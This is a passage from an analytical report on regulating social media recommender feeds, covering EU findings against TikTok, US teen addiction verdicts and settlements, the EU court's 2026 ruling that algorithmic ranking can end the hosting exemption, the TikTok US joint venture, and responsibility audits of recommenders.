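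The evidence on TikTok's button is also more favourable to the company than the Commission implies. The button worked in Kaplan and colleagues' tests, but their software pressed it on every video it recognised as about the unwanted topic, and a distressed teenager is unlikely to be so consistent.

TikTok's own evidence has a different weakness. Its risk report describes "dispersion" models, which are meant to avoid showing a series of similar videos on themes that are harmless once but may be harmful when repeated. Isola observes that the report does not specify how much repetition TikTok tolerates. The report rates the risk from online engagement as medium-high before safeguards and medium after them. Part of the evidence for the lower rating is the number of videos TikTok removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. These removals do not measure repetition,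 because dispersion applies to videos that TikTok allows. TikTok could delete a thousand videos that encourage self-harm and still show a lonely teenager twenty permitted videos about loneliness in a row.

Neither finding had led to a final decision by mid-November 2026. TikTok can respond to the November finding, and the Commission must consult a board of national regulators before it decides. In July, the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Instagram and Facebook. A spokesperson said in September that both companies could still offer commitments but that there was "nothing satisfactory on the table" (Eunews, 2026).

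### The evidence for addiction

Critics question whether "addiction" is the right word. The two main diagnostic manuals, from the American Psychiatric Association and the World Health Organization, do not list social media addiction, although the WHO's does include gaming disorder. Heavy use is weak evidence of addiction, since people also spend a lot of time on things they enjoy. Much of the research on harm compares teenagers who use social media heavily with those who use it less, but unhappiness may itself lead teenagers to scroll more. Meta responded to the Los Angeles verdict by saying that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app".

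None of the three cases depended on a diagnosis, however. A design can make a child lose sleep without making her clinically addicted, and the New Mexico jury only had to find that Meta had misled people. The criticism is strongest against the K.G.M. verdict, because that case concerned one person. Research on large groups can show that a harm is possible or common, but not what would have happened to Kaley if she had grown up without autoplay.

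Assessing risk across a whole population avoids this problem and can detect harm that doesn't show up in an average. Suppose a feature seriously harms one teenager in 200 and slightly pleases the rest. Its average effect on well-being might be close to zero, and a survey might find nothing. Among ten million teenagers, it would still harm 50,000, each of whom would struggle to prove in court that the feature was responsible.

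The Commission says that TikTok's features "may" lead to compulsive behaviour, which is a low standard for requiring a company to redesign its app. A regulator could find such a risk in anything popular, including a gripping series of novels. Experiments would be a better basis for the decision. TikTok could turn off autoplay for a random group of adult users and compare how late they stay up with how late a control group does. If the company has run such tests and withheld the results, it has little reason to complain that the evidence is weak.

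### Free speech and the feed

The companies also argue that regulating a feed means regulating speech, because a platform chooses its feed as a newspaper editor chooses the front page. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's selection and ordering of posts under its own content rules as expression protected by the First Amendment. But the court left open whether the protection extends to an algorithm that responds only to how users behave. A ranking built to raise viewing time is much closer to that kind of algorithm than to an editor's choice.

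This creates some difficulty for a company that relies on both the First Amendment and Section 230. If the ranking is the company's own speech, an injured user can argue that it falls outside Section 230, which protects services from liability for other people's material. A federal appeals court accepted this argument against TikTok in 2024, in a case about a ten-year-old girl who died after the app recommended a "blackout challenge" video. Other courts have rejected it, with some reason, since readers' letters are still other people's words even though the editor who chooses them expresses a judgement.

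Autoplay and notifications are much less expressive than a ranking, so a court could restrict them with less risk to free speech. A time limit doesn't single out any opinion, but it arguably restricts more speech than a ban on autoplay, which Biedscheid thought he could not order. After 90 hours, a 17-year-old in New Mexico loses access to political news and messages about a school protest as well as to stunt videos.

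In Europe, the same objection applies more to the November finding than to the February one. Breaks and an end to endless scrolling would affect all videos alike, but the November finding, about sadness and body image, requires officials to decide which subjects are harmful when shown in large amounts. Some of those videos may come from people describing their recovery. The Commission's proposed remedy, removing viewing time as a signal, is more neutral than the finding because it would apply to every subject.

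*Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* (Dittmer, 2026) calls for binding design rules instead of piecemeal fixes. Dittmer's organisation, Amnesty International, had documented how TikTok's feed can draw children who watch videos about mental health towards depressive and suicidal content. Under general rules, every company would know in advance what it may build, but the rules would also apply to adults who like autoplay. A planned EU law, the Digital Fairness Act, may take a milder approach and require effective controls for turning off features like autoplay.

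### Settlements before the next verdict

The Los Angeles trial was a bellwether, a test case meant to show how similar claims might fare. No other user's claim had reached a verdict by November. Snap, TikTok and YouTube settled the next case before its August trial date, and the plaintiff then dropped the claims against Meta. All the companies settled with the first school district chosen for trial. Two more teenagers' claims ended on 2 November, when Snap settled during jury selection, as Novak Jones (2026) reported in *Snap settles with two teens during trial*. The plaintiffs' lawyers expect the next test trials in March 2027.

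Meta also settled with nearly every US state in August, several days into a federal trial in Oakland, California. Reported totals range from $16 billion to $18 billion over ten years. The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) compares a $17 billion total with Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. On those figures, the average yearly payment would be less than 1 per cent of 2025 revenue. Meta would owe about $5.3 billion of the total only if YouTube and TikTok accept similar terms. The agreement needs court approval, and Meta did not admit wrongdoing.

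The terms require Meta to offer teenagers a feed that isn't personalised and to set a default limit of two hours a day that only a parent can lift, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meta Agrees To $16 Billion Settlement Over Teen Safety Lawsuit*. The feed requirement goes further than the New Mexico order, since a teenager who chose that feed would leave the feedback loop. Biedscheid believed the law prevented him from ordering changes to the algorithm, but a company can agree to a change that a court might not be able to impose.

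An independent auditor with wide access to Meta's information will check how the safeguards work, but the public will learn less than it would have from a full trial. Adam Mosseri, by then the head of Instagram, had begun testifying only the day before the states announced the settlement, and Zuckerberg had not yet testified. The Straits Times notes in *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) that settling early also keeps internal documents out of public view. Outsiders know what Facebook's managers had learned about their ranking by 2020 mainly from the documents Haugen disclosed, and a settlement gives them no comparable information about Instagram's ranking.

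## The European ruling that ranking is control

In New Mexico, Section 230 helped keep Meta's ranking out of the judge's order. Platforms in the European Union have a weaker protection, the hosting exemption, and since June 2026 they may lose it because of their ranking.

The exemption comes from Article 14 of the e-Commerce Directive, an EU law from 2000. A service that stores information at a user's request is not liable for that information as long as the service does not know it is illegal. In a claim for damages, the service must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality obvious. Once it knows, it must promptly remove the material or block access to it. Article 15 adds that governments may not require hosts to monitor everything they store. *When Hosting Becomes Doing* (Baneke, Wolters and Ciusca, 2026) explains that legislators wanted to stop national laws from forcing hosts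 to vet every upload, which would have held back the early internet. They wrote the rule three years before MySpace, the first major social network, launched.

The exemption protects a site from liability, but a site without it isn't automatically liable. Suppose a restaurant sues a review site for damages over a reviewer's false report of food poisoning. The suit fails if the exemption applies. Otherwise, the restaurant still has to show that national law, such as defamation law, makes the site liable for what the reviewer wrote.

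### Neutral and active hosts

The directive's preamble limits the exemption to activity "of a mere technical, automatic and passive nature", in which the provider neither knows of nor controls the information. The Court of Justice of the European Union developed this into a test of whether a host is neutral or active.

In *Google France* (2010), the Court held that Google did not gain knowledge or control merely because its software matched advertisers' keywords with people's searches. In *L'Oréal* (2011), it held that an online marketplace such as eBay could store offers, set its terms and charge a fee without losing the exemption. But a marketplace that helped sellers present their offers better, or promoted the offers, played an active role. In *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), the Court held that a platform could not be found to know about illegal videos merely because it indexed videos, let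 people search them and recommended them according to users' profiles.

In the 2021 case, an adviser to the Court argued that such an algorithm gives a platform control over how results appear, but not over the content. Five years later, the Court decided that controlling how content spreads can be enough.

### An app that warns of police checks

The case concerned a driving app run by the French company Coyote System. A driver who sees a roadside check or an accident presses the matching icon, and the app immediately alerts all its users. Users who think the alert is wrong can dispute it by pressing another icon. An algorithm merges overlapping alerts and removes those that enough users have disputed.

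French law lets the authorities order such apps to hide all alerts around certain police checks. An order can last up to two hours for alcohol and drug tests, and up to 12 hours for other checks, such as those for wanted criminals. It can cover a radius of 10 kilometres outside towns and 2 kilometres inside them. An operator that disobeys risks two years' imprisonment and a fine of €30,000.

Coyote challenged the decree that put this law into effect, arguing that obeying an order would force it to examine its users' messages, contrary to the ban on general monitoring. France's highest administrative court, the Council of State, asked the Court of Justice whether Article 15 rules out such orders when they don't require the operator to know what the messages contain. Article 15 protects only services that qualify for one of the directive's exemptions, so the Court first had to consider whether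 Coyote was a neutral host. It heard the case together with one about age checks on pornographic websites, brought by the Czech companies WebGroup and NKL Associates.

Coyote said that its users controlled the alerts from start to finish. Maciej Szpunar, the Court's adviser in the case, rejected this on two grounds in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar delivered on 18 September 2025* (Szpunar, 2025). First, he argued that the app combines messages into something new, a single picture of the traffic, rather than simply storing them and passing them on. Second, even if this were hosting, Coyote decides through its programming how many reports are needed to confirm or delete an alert and how reliable they must be. Szpunar distinguished this from ordinary recommendation, arguing that a platform does not lose the hosting exemption just because its algorithm indexes content and recommends some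 of it without removing or hiding the rest.

The Court could have decided the point on these narrow grounds, but its judgment of 16 June 2026 contains a broader rule. The legal scholar Lorna Woods quotes the main steps. To be a host under Article 14, a service must be neutral as well as store information. It is not neutral if it has either knowledge of the information or control over it. An operator has control if its algorithm determines "under what conditions, how and in which order of priority" the information spreads, and does so "in the interest of the operator or its service". Categorising and indexing information only to make it easier to find does not count as control.

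Automation is therefore no defence if the operator set the conditions in advance, even if its staff never see a message or intervene. This is a reasonable account of control. A landlord who programs a door to refuse certain visitors controls who comes in, even if he is away when they arrive.

The Court left the French court to apply the test to Coyote. It also held that France may prohibit the alerts even if Coyote is a neutral host. The authorities can order a host to stop specific infringements, and they define the forbidden alerts so narrowly that software can block them automatically. The ban could therefore have survived without the rule on algorithms, which affects Meta and YouTube far more than it affects drivers.

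### What counts as indexing

A video archive that sorts its films by language and date and lets people search them is probably still a host, but a feed that ranks videos by predicted viewing time to sell advertising probably isn't, at least if a court applies the June judgment literally. Many services fall between these two, and lawyers disagree about how many of them the judgment affects.

Conventus Law's *The end of the hosting defence as we know it* raises the possibility that any automatic recommender now falls outside the exemption. De Bandt's *Joined cases WebGroup (C-188/24) and Coyote (C-190/24)*, a law firm's summary, says only that a provider "may" lose its protection. A law firm's note on the legal site Mondaq defends the narrow reading most fully. It points out that the Court cited but did not overturn *YouTube and Cyando*, and concludes that basic recommendation remains neutral.

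The 2021 judgment supports this conclusion less than it seems to. It concerned whether recommending videos shows that a platform knows about illegal ones, and the Court now treats control as a separate question. Both judgments can be right if a recommender gives a platform control without knowledge. But Szpunar observes that whether a provider knows about illegal content matters only once the provider counts as neutral. On that view, the Court must have assumed in 2021 that a platform can recommend videos and still be neutral. In 2026 it should have explained why it no longer thought so, or why Coyote was different.

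Courts could interpret the words "in the interest of the operator or its service" in a way that limits the rule. In *Google France*, the Court's adviser considered Google neutral because its results depended on their relevance to the search, not on Google's interest in any particular site. A company could make the same argument about a feed that shows people what they enjoy. But if it chose viewing time as the objective because longer visits bring in more advertising revenue, the ranking serves the company even when users like the result. Almost every commercial recommender serves its company in this way, so the phrase excludes little unless a court requires a conflict between the company's interest and the user's.

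A chronological feed also puts posts in an order of priority that the operator has set in advance. But it is much more likely to qualify for the indexing exception, because users can easily understand the order and the operator does not favour posts that earn it more money. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *Information society services* (2026), omits both the indexing exception and the operator's interest from its summary of the rule. Taken literally, that summary would cover even a chronological feed.

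### Gambling videos on YouTube

A month later, on 16 July, the Court repeated the rule in *AGCOM v Google Ireland*. AGCOM, Italy's communications regulator, had fined Google €750,000 in 2022 and ordered it to remove 630 YouTube videos under the country's ban on gambling advertising. The videos came from channels in YouTube's Partner Programme, which shares advertising revenue with creators who have enough subscribers and viewing hours. Before admitting a channel, Google reviews the channel's theme, most viewed or newest videos, and details such as video titles and descriptions.

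The Court based its decision on Google's knowledge of the channels, not on control. According to the judgment, which a German law firm reproduces in kanzlei.biz's *EuGH* (2026), Google learns from such a review what a channel is essentially about, so it cannot claim to be a neutral host of that channel even though it has not watched every video. The Italian court must still verify whether Google could reasonably have been unaware that the channels promoted gambling.

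A host does not become active just because it comes across an illegal video by chance or somebody reports one. Article 14 gives hosts the chance to act after they learn of illegal content, so it would be pointless if learning of it made them active. Using software to look for illegal videos doesn't make a host active either. The Partner Programme review is different because it also covers originality and quality, and Google uses it to decide which creators to do business with.

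The Court adds that such a review gives Google knowledge regardless of whether people or software carry it out. It is odd to say that a company knows what only its software has examined. The better argument is that Google chose to collect the information for its own business and could have looked at it.

The Court did not apply its algorithm rule to YouTube, which recommends videos on a huge scale. This is weak evidence for the narrow reading. If every recommender ended the exemption, Google would have lost without any need to discuss the Partner Programme, but the Italian court had asked only about the partnership.

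### Fake advertisements on Facebook and Instagram

On 16 September, the Frankfurt Regional Court ruled against Meta in case 2-06 O 234/25, the first prominent use of the rule against a social media feed. The operator of a German financial website and its founder had sued because fake advertisements used their logo and his picture to recommend investments, allegedly to defraud people. CNA reported that the operator notified Meta of nearly 260 violations in August 2024 alone, and that Meta took up to 62 days to remove some of them.

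The court rejected Meta's defence that it lacked knowledge, because Meta controls the content through its algorithms and advertising practices. The court contrasted this with a purely chronological feed and cited the June judgment. Meta must remove the fake advertisements, pay damages, and disclose details of the advertisements and the revenue they brought in. The judgment was not final when the court announced it. Meta said it disagreed, was considering its next steps, and had taken significant action against such advertisements.

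Control is easier to see in advertising than in an ordinary feed. Meta auctions advertising space, and the result depends partly on the advertiser's bid and the predicted chance that the user will respond. Suppose a fraudster bids €20 for each person who signs up, and the software predicts that 1 per cent of viewers will. Each showing of the fraudster's advertisement is worth €0.20 to Meta on average. A bank bids €10 with a predicted rate of 1.5 per cent, so each showing of its advertisement is worth €0.15. If no other factor counts, the fraudster wins. Meta wrote the rule that made the convincing fraud more profitable to show than the honest offer, even though it did not write the fake advertisement or know about it.

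However, the case is a poor test of how much the new rule changes. Leaving a reported fraud online for 62 days is not acting promptly, so Meta could have lost the exemption for those advertisements under the old rule too. The finding of control matters mainly for advertisements that nobody had reported and for harm that occurred before Meta received a report.

### The Digital Services Act and moderation

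The Court interpreted the e-Commerce Directive, but Articles 6 and 8 of the Digital Services Act have since replaced the directive's Articles 14 and 15. Woods asks whether the discussion will therefore fade, but this seems unlikely because the new articles keep the old exemption almost unchanged. The act's preamble also repeats that a host must not have an active role that gives it knowledge or control. The Frankfurt court has already applied the June judgment to the newer law.

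But the judgment fits other parts of the act badly. The act defines an online platform as a kind of hosting service and requires platforms that use recommender systems to explain how these work, so legislators evidently thought a service could use a recommender and still be a host. If no ranked feed qualified as hosting, a company such as Meta could argue that the act's duties for platforms, including the duty to assess addictive design, do not apply to it. Courts can avoid this result by treating the service as a host in general and denying it the exemption only for the content it controls. In *L'Oréal*, similarly, the marketplace lost its protection only for the offers it had helped to promote.

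The ruling could also discourage moderation. Read literally, it makes a filter that blocks suspected fraud a form of control, because the filter determines whether content spreads, so a platform might be safer doing nothing. The Court's remarks about detection software in the Google case reduce this risk, and under Article 7 of the act a service does not lose the exemption solely because it looks for illegal content in good faith or complies with EU law. Neither helps much with posts that are legal but unpleasant. A platform that demotes insults to keep its users happy is ranking content in its own interest, just as it would be if it promoted them.

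Baneke and colleagues see a general tension between the neutrality required for the exemption and the active role the act requires of the largest platforms. For example, the European Commission wants TikTok to adapt its recommender so that it does not draw teenagers into a series of harmful videos, which TikTok cannot do while remaining passive. Article 7 should protect changes that the law requires, but it is less clear about changes a platform makes before anyone has established that they are required.

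The hosting exemption does not protect a neutral host from every claim. In *Russmedia*, decided in December 2025, someone had used a Romanian marketplace to post an advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services. The marketplace removed it within an hour of her complaint, but copies had already appeared elsewhere. The Court held that the marketplace was a data controller, meaning a body that decides why and how to process personal data, and that the hosting exemption could not release it from its duties under privacy law.

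### Power and over-removal

Supporters of the June judgment think that those with more power should bear more responsibility. Dreyfus' *Online platform liability and algorithms* (2026), written for trademark owners, welcomes the emphasis on how much control an algorithm gives a platform over content. Trademark owners benefit if they can sue a rich platform instead of an anonymous seller, but their argument is sound in cases like the one in Frankfurt, where Meta could alter the auction and find out who had seen the advertisements and the victims could not. A rule based only on knowledge also gives a company a reason not to look too closely at what its software promotes.

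FitzGerald (2026) writes in the Lawfare article *Zombie Formalism in Luxembourg* that the ruling on its face "eviscerates" Europe's equivalent of Section 230, and that the Court owes Europe an explanation. He exaggerates the effect if courts adopt the narrow reading, but he is right about the explanation. In a case about traffic alerts, the Court changed the legal position of nearly every large platform without saying how its rule applies to an ordinary recommender.

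Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Schmon (2026) warns of collateral damage to freedom of expression in *New EU Court of Justice Ruling on Platform Liability*. The danger arises because a platform can lose far more from a post than it gains. Suppose a post accusing a builder of fraud earns a platform 1 cent, and there is a 2 per cent chance that the accusation is false and will cost the platform €5,000 in damages. The expected loss is €100, so the platform will want to delete the post, although it is 98 per cent likely to be lawful. Under the exemption, the platform could leave the post online until someone gave it good reason to think the accusation was false.

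A platform that loses the exemption also loses the protection against general monitoring, because Article 15 and its successor cover only services that qualify for the exemption. National governments could then try to make the platform check everything. They would still have to respect users' fundamental rights, but the platform could no longer stop them just by citing those provisions.

Johnson (2026) calls the standard unworkable in *European Courts Set a Dangerous Precedent for Platform Liability*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank. She argues that platforms cannot know about everything their software ranks, that making them liable does not deter fraudsters, and that they may abandon useful algorithms. Her first point misreads the ruling, since the Court did not treat control as evidence of knowledge. Her second overlooks that advertisers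 depend on the platform. Making Meta liable may not deter a fraudster, but it gives Meta a reason to check who is buying its advertisements.

Her third point is stronger. If chronological feeds are legally safer, companies have a reason to switch to them, but the switch may not make users safer. In the 2020 election study, Facebook's chronological feed contained more content from untrustworthy sources than its ranked feed, though the emergency measures probably explain part of the gap. A rule that treats all ranking alike also gives companies little reason to improve their ranking.

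### Two meanings of control

In the Court's sense, a company has control if it sets the rule by which content spreads. A company can easily do that without being able to bring the outcome to a target, which is what control means to an engineer. Kalman's controllability is a strict version of the engineer's definition.

Coyote decides, for example, how many disputes remove an alert. Suppose the number is three, and one in ten users who pass a false alert disputes it. On a motorway with 60 users an hour, a false alert gets six disputes an hour and disappears after about half an hour. On a country road with three users an hour, it lasts about ten hours. If Coyote lowers the number to one, the false alert on the country road disappears after a little over three hours, but a single mistaken driver on the motorway can delete a true alert. No setting makes the map accurate everywhere, because the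 result depends on drivers Coyote doesn't control.

Facebook's feed shows the same difference on a larger scale. After the 2018 ranking change, its managers could alter the points for a comment whenever they wanted, which is control in the Court's sense. But they could not produce the worthwhile contact between friends that they had announced as the goal.

However, whether an operator has control in the engineer's sense depends on the target.

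| Company | Rule it sets | Outcome it can bring about | Outcome it cannot guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coyote | When the app shows and removes alerts | No alerts near a police check for 12 hours | An accurate map of every road |
| Meta | How posts rank and which advertisements win | The removal of an advertisement that someone has reported | A feed without any fraud or provocation |

Coyote can hide every alert within 10 kilometres of a police check, which is all the French law requires, even though it cannot make its map perfect. Meta cannot stop every fraudster, because those it blocks will change their pictures and wording and try again, but it can remove a reported advertisement in much less than 62 days. So a company that complains in general terms about the complexity of its system may still fully control the outcome that matters in a lawsuit.

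If responsibility required control in the engineer's sense, a company could escape it by building a system so complicated that nobody could predict its effects. This is the responsibility gap that Matthias described. The Court's sense of control avoids the gap, because someone always chose the system's objective and can change it. However, it assumes that the service that stores the posts also ranks them, which is often untrue on open networks such as Bluesky.

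But setting the rule is not enough to justify every kind of liability. The lift operator needed information, time and a model of the door as well as a button, and the Court's test of control requires only the equivalent of the button, which is setting the rule. It would be sensible to use the Court's meaning of control to decide whether a company has to answer for its ranking, and the engineer's to decide whether it must pay for the harm. The second decision would depend on whether the company could reasonably have foreseen and prevented the particular outcome. National laws that require negligence already include this test, so under them a platform that lost the exemption would not have to pay for every illegal post. Where national law imposes liability without fault, a court might not apply the test.

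In the Frankfurt case, this division supports damages for the advertisements that Meta left online after the website's operator had reported them. Damages are harder to justify for an advertisement that nobody had reported and no reasonable filter would have caught. Meta should still have to disclose how often it showed that advertisement and how much it earned from it. There is also a good case for making Meta give up that money, since failing to notice a fraud gives it no better claim to the proceeds.

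## TikTok in the United States: one recommender, several companies

The Court of Justice attributes control to the company that sets the rule for how content spreads. On TikTok's American service, that company is hard to identify. ByteDance owns the recommendation algorithm, a joint venture retrains it, Oracle hosts it and helps inspect it, and companies under ByteDance sell the advertising.

This arrangement results from a 2024 law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business or have it banned in the country. Legislators feared that the Chinese government could obtain Americans' data or alter what they see on the app. A sale had to end ByteDance's control and rule out any cooperation with the company on the recommendation algorithm. President Trump decided in September 2025 that a planned joint venture met these conditions, and the deal closed in January 2026.

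### Who does what

The new company is called TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC, where USDS stands for "U.S. Data Security". Its founding press release, Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, lists three managing investors with 15 per cent each: the private equity firm Silver Lake, the software company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX. ByteDance has 19.9 per cent, and eight other investors share the remaining 35.1 per cent. A company memo that Fortune (2025) described before the deal closed put the stake of affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors at 30.1 per cent. On those figures, they and ByteDance together own 50 per cent.

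The press release doesn't mention who owns the algorithm. Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) reported that the venture would license it from ByteDance. According to Legis1, a political news service, a Congressional Research Service analysis also concluded that ByteDance still owns the intellectual property and the venture has a licensed copy.

ByteDance also kept the businesses that earn money most directly. According to the press release, advertising, e-commerce and marketing stay with the US companies in TikTok's global business. Music Business Worldwide reported in *TikTok splits US workforce as ByteDance retains control of key operations (report)* that some American staff learned they would work for TT Commerce & Global Services LLC, which remains under ByteDance. In November 2026, the German trade publication etailment reported in *TikTok Shop* that the head of TikTok's US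 shop answers to ByteDance's e-commerce chief. Gordon (2026), in *Why China’s ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*, compares the venture to Project Texas, ByteDance's earlier plan to keep American data with Oracle, and notes that the new arrangement still brings ByteDance revenue.

| Function | Party | Unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Owning the algorithm | ByteDance, which licenses a copy to the venture | The terms, and whether ByteDance supplies updates |
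| Retraining, testing and updating it | The venture, using US user data | Which models and which data; who sets the objective |
| Hosting the algorithm and the data | Oracle | Whether any data flow back to ByteDance |
| Inspecting the code | The venture, with Oracle's help | Whether the first review is complete; whether Oracle can block an update |
| Moderating content | The venture | Whether it uses software licensed from ByteDance |
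| Selling advertising and running the shop | US companies under ByteDance | What they learn about individual users |
| Connecting the US app to TikTok elsewhere | US companies of TikTok's global business | How far this affects which foreign videos Americans see |

Many of the unconfirmed points come from a letter that Senator Edward Markey (2026) sent the venture on 29 May. He asked for a copy of the licence and asked whether ByteDance had handed over the code once or would continue to oversee it.

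### What retraining can change

The venture's main safeguard against manipulation is to retrain the algorithm on American data. Retraining changes the model's predictions but not its objective, such as the points Facebook gave for comments. The venture has also promised to "update" the algorithm, which could include changing the objective, but it hasn't said whether it will.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Mandated TikTok Transparency is Needed to Protect US Users*, raise two further doubts. The first is that the licence might forbid the venture to change controls that ByteDance built in to satisfy Chinese law, which reading the licence would resolve. The second is that a political slant might survive retraining. This is well founded for at least one kind of control. If a filter discards videos about some topic before ranking, the log contains no reactions to them, so a model trained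 on that log cannot learn that anyone would have watched them. Resolving the second doubt requires tests by outside researchers, which MacCarthy and Schonander also want.

The other safeguard is code review. Markey cites a Justice Department official who said in 2024 that TikTok had two billion lines of code, which Oracle had estimated would take three years to review. The official also thought that no review could show that a feature served only commercial purposes. Markey adds that if ByteDance sent an urgent security update, the venture would have to choose between leaving users exposed during a long review and installing code it hadn't properly read. Open Terms Archive's *The TikTok saga* claims that Oracle can audit the algorithm but can't change it alone or block ByteDance's updates. The press release suggests otherwise. It says the venture will "validate" the code with Oracle's help,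 which would mean little if they had to accept whatever they found.

### Whether ByteDance still has control

The US government considers the matter settled. On 16 July, a Justice Department opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), concluded that federal employees may use TikTok on official phones. Vought (2026), in *Rescission of M-23-13*, then withdrew the White House guidance that had implemented the ban. The ban covered apps developed or provided by ByteDance or a company it owns. The opinion interprets "owns" as holding a controlling stake, which a shareholder with 19.9 per cent of the votes does not have. The 2024 law also sets its threshold for foreign control at 20 per cent.

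The opinion's reasoning about shares is sound as far as it goes. Its finding that ByteDance no longer develops the app is less convincing, because it is based on the venture's retraining of the algorithm. Retraining changes the numbers inside a model, but the code around it may still be ByteDance's. The opinion also relies on a letter from the venture's own general counsel for its facts. Markey considers the licence the kind of continuing relationship that Congress wanted to end. He says the public has too little information to judge whether the safeguards would prevent ByteDance from manipulating the feed, though he doesn't claim that it has done so since January.

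The Office of Legal Counsel and the Court of Justice are partly discussing different kinds of control. The Office of Legal Counsel means the power to direct a company through votes. The Court of Justice means setting the rule by which content spreads, which a company can do without holding any shares. If ByteDance wrote the recommender's objective and the licence forbids changing it, ByteDance sets that rule even though it lacks the votes to direct the venture. If the venture received a complete copy of the recommender and may rewrite it freely, ByteDance's ownership of the original hardly matters for the feed.

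### One harmful video

Suppose a creator in Canada posts a video telling people with diabetes to replace their insulin with a herbal tea. Viewers watch it to the end and share it, and over a weekend the software recommends it to two million Americans. One of them stops taking insulin and ends up in hospital.

The venture was in the best position to see the video, because it moderates the service and would normally receive users' reports. It could also have stopped the video within minutes, since it has the final say over moderation. Oracle would probably have learned nothing, because reading source code doesn't reveal which videos are spreading. ByteDance's global business could have seen the video on the Canadian service and removed it there, perhaps before many Americans had watched it. It is unknown whether ByteDance would have warned the venture.

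Deleting the video achieves little if the software favours all miracle-cure videos because people watch them to the end. Someone would have to lower the reward for completed views. The venture may be free to do this, or it may need agreement from ByteDance, which has a reason to refuse, since its advertising business earns more when people watch longer. The venture is clearly the operator for a single video, but who the operator is for the whole pattern depends on a licence that the public hasn't seen.

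### Joint data controllers

A similar division of power arose in a European privacy case, *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018). A German education company ran a Facebook page. Facebook placed cookies on visitors' devices and gave the company anonymous statistics about them. A regulator ordered the company to close the page because neither the company nor Facebook had told visitors about this. The company replied that it had no influence over how Facebook used the data.

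The Court of Justice held that the company and Facebook were joint data controllers, since both helped decide why and how Facebook processed the visitors' data. The company had given Facebook the opportunity to collect the data by opening the page, and it had chosen criteria for the statistics, such as age and location. It was responsible even though it never had access to the data. The Court added that joint controllers need not be equally responsible, since they may take part at different stages and to different degrees.

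In *Fashion ID* (2019), an online clothes shop had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website, which made visitors' browsers send data to Facebook even if the visitors never clicked the button or had no Facebook account. The Court held the shop jointly responsible for collecting and sending the data, because it had chosen to include the button and gained publicity from it. The shop was not responsible for what Facebook did with the data afterwards.

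Under the General Data Protection Regulation, joint data controllers must agree on who performs which duties and make the essence of that agreement available to the people whose data they process. Someone who suffers damage from unlawful processing can claim the full amount from any controller responsible for it. That controller can then recover the others' shares from them. The injured person therefore does not have to resolve the problem of many hands by working out each controller's share of the responsibility.

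American courts would not apply these rules to the venture, but under them ByteDance could not avoid responsibility merely because Oracle keeps the data out of its reach. If ByteDance decides what the software predicts and which behaviour it learns from, it helps to decide why and how the venture processes the data. The venture could not claim to be only a licensee, because it chose to run the software on its users. The companies would also have to disclose the main terms of their arrangement, which would answer much of Markey's letter.

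The principle would not settle whether ByteDance is still involved today. A company that only supplies software is not usually a data controller, so ByteDance could argue, citing *Fashion ID*, that its part ended when it delivered the code. This would be a good argument if ByteDance transferred the code once, but a poor one if it sends new versions every month. The principle also covers only the use of personal data. The patient might have a claim if the software had inferred her diabetes from her viewing without permission, but not simply because the video was false. The Court also provided no method for measuring the "different degrees" of responsibility.

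### Degrees of responsibility

The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed such a method in 2004. They give a factor that contributed to an outcome a degree of responsibility of 1/(1 + *k*), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would make the factor decisive while leaving the outcome as it was. The degree is 1 if the factor is already decisive (*k* = 0) and 0 if no such changes could make it decisive.

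Suppose three retrieval sources nominate the insulin video for a user. One retrieves popular videos, another videos that similar users watched, and the third videos like those the user has liked. Any one of them would have been enough to put the video in the feed, so switching off the first source removes the video only if the other two are already off. This means *k* = 2 and the first source's degree is 1/3. The same is true of the other two sources.

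Under the ordinary legal test of whether the harm would have happened without a given factor, none of the three sources would be responsible. Chockler and Halpern's formula avoids that result. But unlike the 70 and 30 per cent that the Los Angeles jury assigned to Meta and YouTube, its degrees of responsibility are not shares of a whole. If the video had needed a nomination from every source, each would have a degree of 1, because switching off any one would have kept the video out.

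The formula also gives each source a lower degree when sources are redundant. If a company adds a fourth source supplying the same video, each source's degree falls to 1/4, though the feed is no safer. If one company runs all the sources and an auditor treats them as a single factor, that factor's degree is 1 again. The result therefore depends on how the auditor divides the sources into factors, and a company under investigation would want them divided into many small factors.

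### An audit with nine retrieval routes

*FunnelAudit* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to a recommender with nine retrieval routes, which are sources of candidates like the three above. The researchers reconstructed the recommender from a published design and used public records of film ratings, beauty product reviews and online purchases. Each route supplies up to 200 items, the software combines them, and a ranking model displays the top ten.

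An auditor first writes an "accountability contract". It specifies the disputed event, such as a film's absence from someone's top ten, the controls under review, who owns each control, and how the auditor may change it. The auditor may change a route only by switching it off. The software then tries every combination of routes, 2⁹ = 512 in all, and recomputes the later stages each time. It uses the results to find the smallest *k* for each route.

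In one example, *Mary Poppins* ranked 15th for a user and so missed the top ten. One route had not nominated the film, and switching off that route alone made no difference. With three other routes off, the film was still outside the top ten, but switching off the first route as well lifted it to sixth place. That route had been giving points to competing films, which kept *Mary Poppins* out of the 200 candidates that reached the ranking model. With *k* = 3, the route's degree of responsibility for the film's absence is 1/4.

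Li and colleagues examined 258,809 cases in which a user later rated, reviewed or bought the item. They compared three ways of combining the nominations, one of which added a tenth control, a rule that limits how many items each route supplies. Depending on the data and the method, between 4.2 and 16.2 per cent of cases had at least one responsible control. Every displayed item had one, since switching off all the routes removes everything, but only 2.4 to 10.2 per cent of missing items did. For the other missing items, the audit found that none of the controls under review was responsible, but it can't rule out the ranking model, which it never changes.

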